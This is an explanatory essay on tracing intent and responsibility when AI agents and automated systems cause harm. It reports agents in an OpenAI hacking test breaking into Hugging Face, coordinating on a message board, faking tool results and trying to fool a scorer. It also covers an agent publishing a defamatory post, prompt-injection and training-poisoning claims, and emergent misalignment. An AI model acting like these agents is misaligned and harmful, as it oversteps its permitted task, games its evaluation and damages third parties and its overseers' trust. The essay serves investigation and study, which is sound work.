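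Contag and colleagues examined the code of 926 versions of the engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them, spanning eight years. Like Coscia's cancellation rules, the conditions in this code existed before the harm and are hard to explain innocently. A car may have a good reason to recognise that it is on rollers, for example so that its stability control does not react when only two wheels are turning, but that doesn't explain why it should pollute more once the test is over.

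The code was less informative about who was responsible. Bosch supplied the engine computers and wrote their software, which carmakers adjusted with settings for each model. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had created the defeat device and Volkswagen had switched it on. But a carmaker could in theory switch on a supplier's function without understanding it, then copy the mistake from model to model. The number of cars involved doesn't rule that out, because one setting can spread as easily as Knight Capital's faulty code did.

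Evidence of motive and knowledge came from other sources. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's soot filter could last only 50,000 miles under normal use, not the required 120,000. Relaxing the controls outside the test reduced wear on the filter. In his guilty plea, the Volkswagen engineer James Liang admitted that he and others had realised their new diesel engine could not satisfy both customers and stricter American limits, so they planned to use software to cheat the test. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*, the engineering company IAV knew that the cars did not meet the standards and worked with Volkswagen to design and test the cheating software. IAV agreed to pay a $35 million penalty.

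According to the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felonies, including conspiracy to defraud the United States and American customers, and obstruction of justice for destroying documents about the scheme. The destruction is further evidence that employees knew the software was not an innocent feature, although people also destroy documents to hide a mistake.

No jury had to decide what Volkswagen intended, because the company entered a plea. Its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice forbids it to contradict the agreed facts in public, but this does not apply to employees defending their own cases. The company accepted responsibility for its employees' actions, so its plea could not establish what any particular manager knew.

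## How is an AI agent's action traced to the person who ran it?

Unlike the cars that were rigged to pass the emissions test, an AI agent that reaches its victim over the internet may have nothing on it that identifies its maker. In that case, investigators have to find out who was running it before they can ask what that person intended.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "an autonomous AI agent system" had run the attack from start to finish. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it named no suspect and did not know which AI model the agents used.

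Hugging Face could tell that software was at work because the attack consisted of many thousands of small actions spread over a swarm of short-lived computing environments. This pattern reveals little about who ran the software. The company thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Either would have pointed to someone who had chosen an unrestricted tool for an attack. The company did not mention the correct explanation, that a leading AI developer was testing its own models.

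Hugging Face, the victim, had much better evidence of what the agents had done than of who ran them. It recovered about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, from logs the agents had left in a code sandbox. The actions ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The company could use its logs to work out the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

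The actions also gave some hints about the aim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, noticed that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the command (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The setting is reasonable evidence against vandalism but not against theft, because a careful thief also avoids damage that might set off an alarm.

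The intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI by comparing the two companies' records. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to agents in one of the company's tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept on an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

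The credentials, the account and the server name together were hard to explain as coincidence. The credentials alone would not have been conclusive, because the agents had found some of them in a public dataset, where an unrelated thief could have found them too. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability.

OpenAI's admission is strong evidence of who ran the agents, since a company has little to gain by falsely confessing to a break-in. It is weaker evidence of why the agents attacked, because the explanation OpenAI gave in the same announcement, that the models had been pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal", is also the one that suits the company best.

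### What only the operator could supply

If an OpenAI employee had told the agents to steal from Hugging Face, the company's logs might have looked much the same. To rule that out, investigators needed to see the agents' instructions, reasoning text and run settings, all of which OpenAI held. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, examined much of this material at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

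OpenAI had given nearly all of the agents, perhaps all, tasks from a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a target program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. So a human had ordered some hacking, but only of the target program. The instructions allowed the agent to exploit only one specified weakness and included a warning that it would fail if it used any other approach.

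The settings that people at OpenAI chose help explain how the attack grew so large. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public models have, launched tens of thousands of agents, and given some of them enough computing budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. With settings like these, agents can turn a narrow instruction into a broad campaign without further orders.

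The agents' reasoning text changed the account of their motive. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR found that they could already produce any flag, having worked out how within hours of starting to swap messages on a shared board. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve by permitted means, and the agents expected the test's automatic scorer to check how they had obtained their flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

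The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, and an agent could have passed just by handing in its flag. This mistake is useful evidence about who decided on the attack, because an employee who ran the test and wanted a high score should have known there was no need to break into another company.

METR could also follow the plan from one agent to the next. On 9 July an agent found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. A second agent found some on 10 July, and early the next morning it worked out how to read files on one of the company's servers. A third then posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Of roughly 1,200 agents that used the board, about 700 joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

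A human organiser should have left traces in these records, such as an unusual starting instruction or messages on the board that no agent had written. METR looked for the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. METR did this to check that its data was complete, but the result also suggests that few, if any, of the messages came from a person giving orders. A single decisive message from a person could still be among the rest.

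OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended, and there is good evidence that nobody ordered the attack, but that doesn't rule out carelessness. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI made some fixes and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the agents set up the message board. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

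Whether these lapses were reckless, negligent or neither depends on what the staff understood at the time, and the agents' transcripts cannot show that. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some legal experts think any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden.

### An inquiry at the operator's invitation

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working through seven questions they had agreed on with the company. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they collaborated, and whether the test had contributed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimated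 that they used about $400,000 worth.

On their first visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection was useful for studying the attack but could easily miss what came before it. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. Most had small pieces missing, and about 7% contained tool results that the agents had deliberately faked.

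Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the attackers. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third gave too favourable an account of an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A court would probably be uneasy about evidence summarised by a model that had also powered some of the attackers.

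OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR says the report notes any other removals that mattered to its conclusions. METR did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and it acknowledged that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

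The investigation at OpenAI was more limited than what METR had itself called for. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run the models involved, search their training data and interview staff, possibly over weeks or months. The investigators at OpenAI spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. The agreed questions also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI had investigated it.

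Outsiders had pressed for more disclosure from the start. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said in July that OpenAI should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI and METR published their reports in August. OpenAI's did not include the prompt it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's described the instructions but did not reproduce them in full.

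The most important omission for judging intent is the wording of the prompts OpenAI gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or rewrite. If OpenAI had added a line urging the agents to succeed by any means, the attack would look much more foreseeable. There is no evidence that it did, but publishing the prompts would show whether they included such a line.

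A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the method "would fail catastrophically" against a real threat. Another agreed that the limits on access were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice. The first criticism seems right about AI systems that can hide their reasoning or corrupt the analysis. For determining whether a person ordered the attack, the more important weakness is that METR had to request its data from OpenAI, which could have left out an order it wanted to hide. Hugging Face's logs provide an independent check on what the agents did, but not on what anyone had told them to do.

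### A hostile blog post and an anonymous operator

In an earlier case, the victim, Scott Shambaugh, never obtained the operator's full records. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to its code. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an agent program, responded with a link to a blog post attacking him.

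In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that, according to the public record of the account's activity, it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the pattern would look the same if the operator had stepped in during the eighth hour and told the agent to write about him. Shambaugh accepted that it was still unclear whether somebody had directed the post.

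Later, on The Shamblog, he set out further inferences from the text. The agent's posts had familiar marks of AI writing and obvious factual errors. The agent had also researched and written about 1,000 words at a time, faster than a person could have done by hand. The operator's later anonymous statement had spelling mistakes, a wandering style and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts used straight ones. These differences suggest that the operator did not write the attack, but they don't show whether the operator asked for it.

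The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates the operator's statement to mid-February. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were supposedly very short, such as "respond how you want". When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction to the blog post, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

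This kind of evidence is fragile. Between two denials in the statement, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests a missing "not", but only the original messages could confirm that. The operator had also switched between AI models from several companies so that none of them had the full picture. No single company could therefore supply the whole history.

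Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI. For the 20% scenario, he cited, among other things, that nobody could verify the operator's account and that the operator had waited six days to come forward. For the 5% scenario, he noted that this type of attack had not happened before. These are the victim's own estimates, but if they are about right, a claim that the operator meant to defame him would fail even on the civil standard. A claim of carelessness would have a better chance because it would not depend on the operator having ordered the attack.

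Some readers objected to calling the agent autonomous. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg wrote that nobody could know whether it was "unless we see the prompt". The public record did leave the question open, but even seeing the prompt would not always settle it.

### What instructions can prove

The operator published SOUL.md, one of the agent's instruction files, which described the personality it should have. The file included the instruction "Don’t stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It also included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. Nothing in it mentioned Shambaugh or suggested attacking people who rejected the agent's code.

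If the published version is genuine, a configuration file like this is a standing instruction written before the event, like Coscia's cancellation rules. But "Don't stand down" describes an attitude rather than particular actions, which Coscia's rules did specify. That instruction makes a hostile reply more foreseeable, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted one.

The file's authorship was also uncertain. OpenClaw supplies a default version that tells the agent to update the file as it learns. The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thought the misspelt lines sounded human and others sounded like AI. If the operator wrote "Don't stand down", the line is evidence of the operator's attitude. If the agent added it, it matters more whether the operator noticed the line and left it there. A saved history of the file, which Shambaugh had asked for, could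 show whether the operator or the agent wrote the line.

Prompts are usually more specific than configuration files, but people can write the same prompt for different purposes. An ExploitGym prompt to break into a system looks incriminating to anyone who doesn't know it is part of a test. A request for someone's home address looks harmless until an investigator learns that a court has ordered the user to stay away from that person.

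A full chat history can show how a request developed and what the user knew at each stage. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to get a tenant to move out by June. The agent replies that it could send a letter that appears to come from a court, and the landlord answers, "Whatever works." He never asks for a forgery, but his answer looks like approval of one when read after the agent's suggestion. If the agent had sent the letter without mentioning it, the same two messages would show only that he was impatient for the tenant to leave.

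A user who drops a request after the agent refuses it as illegal has probably made a mistake. If he instead rewords it five times until the agent agrees, that is evidence that he wanted the result despite the warning. He may also have been curious or testing the agent, so investigators should check whether he did anything with the answer.

The agent's reasoning text needs more caution, because a line such as "the user wants the tenant frightened" is the model's interpretation, not the landlord's statement. Chat histories are also tied to accounts, so someone still has to prove who was using the account, as prosecutors had to connect Coscia to his user identities.

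### Cheating without an order

Investigators have good reason not to treat a chat history with no improper request as a sign of innocence. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a financial incentive to cheat and let them instruct a machine to do the task for them.

In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others had a machine do the reporting, and the experimenters varied how they could instruct it:

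- **By rules:** participants specified which number the machine should report for each roll. About 75% stayed honest.
- **By examples:** participants chose the data from which the machine would learn, which could contain honest or dishonest reports. Honesty was lower than with rules.
- **By a goal:** participants set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. Only about 12% to 16% stayed honest.

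Köbis and colleagues found that people asked a machine for more cheating when they didn't have to tell it exactly what to do. Participants who gave the machine rules had to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die showed a two, while those who set a dial only had to ask for profit. The effect held whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to.

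None of the people who used the dial, honest or dishonest, wrote an order to lie, so the absence of such an order could not help an investigator tell the two groups apart. The position of the dial could help, because the only way to earn more from a given roll was to misreport it.

Real goals are rarely so clear. A manager who tells an agent to increase sales has many honest ways in mind, and the instruction alone doesn't show whether he also hoped for dishonest ones. An investigator would need to know whether honest methods could have reached the target, and whether the manager had seen the agent cheat before. The stakes in the experiment were also small, so while its percentages show that a vague instruction can conceal a dishonest aim, they don't measure how many operators accused of a serious crime have one.

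In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for AI models and for human assistants. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human assistant who refuses to lie can later testify about the request, but when a model complies, the only record may be one that the operator controls.

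### The information an investigator should ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sets out what investigators need to identify the causes of an incident. It divides causes into features of the system, such as its training, features of the situation, such as planted instructions, and errors in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request. The information falls into three groups:

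- **Activity logs:** the developer's and user's prompts, the outside material the agent read, its reasoning text, and its actions.
- **System documentation and access:** descriptions of the system, logs of changes to it, and enough access to reconstruct or rerun the incident.
- **Tool information:** which tools the agent could use and what they allowed it to do.

Developers and the companies that deploy agents often hold information that nobody else has. The paper recommends that they include some of it in incident reports by default and give the rest to investigators on request. It acknowledges that some of this material is sensitive, including users' prompts and documentation for proprietary models.

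Each kind of record helps identify only some of the possible causes. For example, documentation and change logs can reveal a fault in the system but not whether the agent misunderstood its task. In the Hugging Face case, the actions alone suggested a theft of test answers, and investigators needed the reasoning text to correct that impression.

The paper's list is meant for finding causes, so an investigator who also has to establish a person's guilt should add evidence such as messages between colleagues, payment records and the names of everyone with access to the account. If two people shared the account that ran MJ Rathbun, even a complete log containing an order to attack Shambaugh would not show which of them had typed it.

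## Could someone else have steered the system or planted the behaviour?

Once investigators trace an action to someone's account or computer, that person may reply that someone else was controlling it. Defendants made this argument long before AI agents existed. Lawyers call it the Trojan horse defence, after programs that people install unknowingly, usually because an attachment or download is disguised as something else.

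### The Trojan horse defence

In September 2001 an attack from Aaron Caffrey's home computer in Dorset, England, severely slowed the Port of Houston's web systems. The Register (2003) reported that both sides at his trial accepted that the attack had come from his computer. Prosecutors said Caffrey had been aiming at someone in a chat room and had hit the port by mistake. Caffrey, who admitted belonging to a hacker group, said intruders had taken over his computer with a Trojan and planted the evidence.

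Examiners found attack tools on Caffrey's computer but no Trojan. An expert witness saw no sign that anyone had planted evidence, according to a ZDNet article that Feher (2003) reposted to a mailing list. The defence argued that a Trojan could have wiped itself, while the prosecution's expert said no such technology existed. The jury acquitted Caffrey after three hours.

Caffrey's acquittal doesn't establish that there was a Trojan, because he didn't have to prove his story. The prosecution had to exclude it beyond reasonable doubt. A clean disk is evidence against an ordinary Trojan, but a program that erases itself would also leave a clean disk.

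Other defendants had expert evidence of malware. Karl Schofield's expert found a Trojan on his computer, which Schofield said had arrived the day before the indecent images he was accused of downloading (Pinsent Masons' *Trojan horse defence results in child porn acquittal*). Later that year, an expert found 11 Trojans and a virus on the computer of a man named Green, and prosecutors dropped the charges (Pinsent Masons' *Porn charges dropped with Trojan horse defence*).

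Finding malware on a computer doesn't prove that it was responsible, because plenty of innocent and guilty people have infected computers. Examiners also need to know when the malware arrived, what it could do, and what the owner was doing on the computer at the time. A Trojan built to steal passwords wouldn't explain downloaded pictures. It also helps to check what the malware didn't change. *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, a set of slides from CERIAS, a computer security centre at Purdue University, mentions an American accountant named Pitts who blamed a virus for errors in his tax documents. The virus had supposedly changed his own documents but not his clients', which is suspiciously selective, although the jury acquitted him.

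The slides conclude that examiners need better ways to reconstruct events on a computer. Rasch (2004), a former head of the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, recommended audit logs and stronger access controls. Without this work, courts can also convict the wrong person. A Connecticut court convicted the substitute teacher Julie Amero of risking injury to children because of what a classroom computer had displayed, but the conviction was later vacated. The computer had been infected with spyware, according to Forensics Wiki's *Legal issues*.

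In *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2004) suspected that the defence worked mainly because the public was unfamiliar with computers, and that its success might not last. They were largely right about criminal trials. Over the next ten years, no published American case ended in an acquittal with a Trojan as the main defence, though the defence sometimes helped defendants negotiate a plea. It did much better in civil suits over illegal file-sharing, probably because copyright owners often had little evidence beyond an internet address that several people could have used. Richard, Case and colleagues (2020) still described it as a common defence.

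### Testing a claim of prompt injection

An operator whose AI agent has done harm can similarly claim that text planted by a third party took control of the agent. This claim is often easier to test than Caffrey's. A Trojan can erase itself, but an agent has to read planted text to be affected by it, so a complete transcript should contain a copy even if the third party has deleted the original.

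Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent sends £40,000 to an account nobody recognises. The finance director, whom the police suspect of theft, says that an invoice contained an instruction to pay that account. Investigators should first check whether the agent prepared the payment before it opened the invoice. If it did, the invoice could not have caused the payment.

If the invoice came first, they can rerun the same version of the agent with the same instructions and files, both with and without the suspicious text. They need many runs of each kind because the agent's response can vary. If the agent makes the payment in 70 of 100 runs with the text and in none without it, the text almost certainly made the difference. If it pays in about 70 runs either way, the cause is something else, perhaps the director's own instructions.

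Rare behaviour is harder to test. An agent that makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not making it in 100 runs. So a clean set of runs without the text can't rule out that the agent would have made the mistake anyway. Misbehaviour alone isn't a sign of injection, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond their task without an outsider prompting them.

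Even a clear result shows only that the text caused the payment. The director could have written the fake invoice himself, to steal the money and have an excuse ready. Investigators would need to find out who sent it, who controlled the receiving account, and whether the director knew which wording the agent would obey. If he had tried out similar invoices the week before, that would be evidence that he planted this one. Even if a stranger wrote it, the firm may have been careless to let an agent pay new accounts without anyone's approval.

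### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows that account records can mislead investigators. On 29 October someone used one engineer's computer and another engineer's credentials to run a script that drained the exchange's wallets. Binance put the total loss at about $6.34 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). An investigator who looked only at whose computer and credentials were used would have suspected the two engineers, who were both victims by Binance's account.

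Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, reports Binance's explanation. In September someone posing as a project director approached a third engineer through a job-hunting site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code to his work computer. On 20 October the attacker used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the other two engineers' machines. One of those two had also downloaded a tampered program in June. Binance noticed at the time, replaced the device and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

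Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the AI tool was the only real novelty in the Binance hack. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model" (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

To work out who was responsible, investigators would need to know how the attacker controlled the tool. If he planted text that the tool processed as an instruction, they could remove the text and see whether the behaviour stopped. If he gave the tool orders from the engineer's computer, there would be no planted text to remove. The requests in the tool's log would appear to come from an employee, so investigators would have to look on the computer itself for evidence of someone else, such as malicious code and its connections to an outside server.

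The stolen money provides separate evidence. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and that the FBI published the addresses where the group was keeping the funds. North Korea rejects the accusation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance promised to absorb the loss, so it had no obvious reason to stage the theft.

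Binance had a reason to present itself as the victim of a very sophisticated attack. Its account was preliminary, and it planned to invite outside experts to review the findings but gave no timetable. It had detected 57 suspected North Korean threats earlier in the year, which shows that its defences often worked but would make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

Segal pointed out that an employee who suspects that a job interview has infected a work computer can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. He stressed that he didn't know whether this had happened at Binance. Still, the dilemma makes an employee's silence after a break-in weak evidence that they helped the thieves.

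### Stray drones and a claim of jamming

Governments also argue that somebody else sent a machine off course. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Russia denied targeting Poland. Its ally Belarus said some of the drones had "lost their course" because of jamming, according to Newsday. Jamming disrupts the signals a drone uses to navigate, and Ukraine uses it to divert Russian attacks. If Belarus was right, the harm in Poland was partly a side effect of Ukraine defending itself.

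The type of drone makes this plausible. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys without the anti-jamming antennas fitted to Russia's better drones. They often go far off course and had previously strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, though never in such numbers (Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors*). The chief of Belarus's general staff said his forces had shot down some of the strays and exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania (Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). That would be odd for an ally helping with a deliberate incursion, though it could also be good cover for one. US President Donald Trump thought a mistake was possible (Chronicle.lu's *Ukraine says Russia drone incursion part of pressure plan against West*, 2025).

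Those who thought it was deliberate relied mainly on the number of drones. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, accepted that one or two might have malfunctioned, but said that with 19 it "defies imagination that it could have been accidental". Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, agreed that several drones losing their way began to look deliberate, but conceded that intent is hard to prove.

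The number of strays is strong evidence against an accident if each drone went astray independently. If one drone in 20 malfunctioned that way, it would be extraordinary for 19 in a group of 40 to do so. But jamming can affect many drones at once, so 19 strays might be the result of one accident. The number of drones that didn't stray matters too. In November 2025 the Polish general Maciej Klisz said that several hundred had flown towards Poland on the night of the incursion and 23 had crossed the border, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland revises drone threat assessment* (2025). *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland* (Bryjka and Wójtowicz, 2025) gave an earlier count of 21. A few strays out of several hundred are easier to explain by interference than 19 out of 19 would be.

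The routes are more informative. Klisz said that some drones had flown as far as 300 kilometres into Poland. That distance suggests intent but doesn't prove it, because a drone that has lost its satellite signal may keep flying in roughly the same direction until its fuel runs out. A change of course over Poland towards an airfield would be much harder to explain by jamming. Polskie Radio's *Experts debunk false claims about drones over Poland* (2025) reports that Mariusz Cielma, who edits a Polish military technology magazine, rejected the claim that Ukrainian jamming had pushed the drones into Poland.

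What the drones carried turned out to be poor evidence of intent. Early reports described them all as unarmed decoys, and some Russian military bloggers took this as a sign that Russia was testing NATO's air defences, according to bne IntelliNews' *What were Russian drones doing in Poland?*. Others could equally have concluded that Russia meant no harm. Investigators later found that several of the drones had carried explosives, Klisz said in an interview covered by UNITED24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* (2025). That made the incursion more dangerous than Poland had first thought, but drones sent to attack Ukraine would carry explosives too.

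Euronews (2025) reported that Polish officials called the incursion a "deliberate Russian provocation" within days, when it was still unclear what had hit a damaged house in the village of Wyryki. Military counterintelligence and prosecutors were examining the wreckage, flight paths and crash sites (Militarnyi, *Poland Investigates Russian Drones Crashed in September*, 2025), and the investigation was still open in November (Euromaidan Press, *Poland still analyzing Russian drones that fell during September airspace breach*, 2025). By then Poland had revised the number of drones and established that some were armed, but neither finding proved that Russia had sent them into Poland on purpose. A destination in Poland stored in a drone's navigation computer would come close to proving it.

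NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, avoided the question by calling the incursion "reckless" whatever Russia had intended. This is a good argument if he meant "reckless" in the legal sense. Russia knew that Gerberas had strayed into neighbouring countries before and that Ukraine jams drones, and it still sent large numbers of them close to the Polish border. For military purposes, why the drones crossed the border may matter even less. Keir Giles of the research institute Chatham House pointed out in the BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?* that Russia would learn from NATO's response either way.

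### An unauthorised change to Grok

An employee may already have access to a system that an outsider would have to break into or interfere with from a distance. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that in the early hours of 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each user's question. The company said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the normal review.

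Outsiders could verify the behaviour. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about white genocide. A bias learned in training would normally appear mainly in answers to related questions. Grok suddenly began raising the same subject whatever people asked, and then stopped, which fits a changed instruction much better. That part of xAI's explanation was therefore convincing even without access to its records.

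Outsiders couldn't verify that the change was unauthorised. The wording of a prompt doesn't reveal who approved it, and xAI didn't publicly name the person responsible. Musk himself had accused South Africa of persecuting white people, which led some critics to doubt the company's account. But his views aren't evidence that he knew about the change, and an employee who shared them or wanted to please him could have acted alone.

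xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor its answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions in future, provided that the published version is the one Grok actually uses. It can't show who edited the prompt in May. For that, an investigator would need the history of edits, the access logs and the messages between the people involved.

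In February, xAI had already blamed an employee for instructing Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. If the company's account of both incidents is right, nobody in charge wanted either change. But after the first one, xAI knew that a single employee could alter what Grok told the public, so its failure to prevent the second looks careless.

### Planted in training, or a side effect?

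Anyone with access to a system prompt can read it, but a tendency a model acquired in training is spread across billions of numerical settings, and examining them doesn't normally reveal whether anyone intended it.

The security company CrowdStrike faced this question when it tested DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, and published its results in November 2025. Its researchers asked the model to write code and varied irrelevant details of the request, such as who the code was for. Without politically sensitive details, the code had serious security flaws in 19% of cases. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning text.

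The results look suspicious because a customer's location should make no difference to the security of the code, and a saboteur might well want a model to write weak code for China's political opponents. But the difference was only about eight percentage points, and most of the code for Tibet had no serious flaws, so an attacker who wanted to break into a particular system there could hardly have relied on it. The small difference doesn't rule out sabotage, though, since a subtle effect would be harder to detect.

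CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold the government's "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply might have taught it to associate certain words with something negative, with worse code as an unintended side effect. CrowdStrike had no access to the training records that could have confirmed this, and called for more research.

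It compared its results to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many other situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

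The researchers had chosen the insecure code, but nothing in it mentioned enslaving anyone. To find the cause of the wider change, they trained another copy on the same code but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone couldn't explain the result. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.

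In 2026 Betley, Warncke and colleagues published an expanded version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature*. They reported the effect in models from several developers, with misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. This makes it harder to dismiss the first result as a quirk of GPT-4o. However, the researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples, and the percentages depend heavily on the questions they asked.

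A harmful tendency in a model is weak evidence that anyone wanted it. A developer who buys poor-quality code and trains a model on it without checking might get a model that misbehaves in ways nobody had thought of. People can also craft training data to cause such misbehaviour covertly, so an innocent-looking dataset doesn't rule out sabotage.

If the developer has kept copies of the model from different stages of training, investigators can test each one to find out when the behaviour first appeared. They can then retrain the last copy that lacks the behaviour, leaving out the suspicious data, to see whether the behaviour still appears. If the effect CrowdStrike reported appeared only after DeepSeek's political training, that would support the innocent explanation, but investigators would still want to know who chose the training examples, whether any of them involved code, and whether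 anyone noticed the effect before DeepSeek released the model.

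## Who must keep records, and what follows when they are missing?

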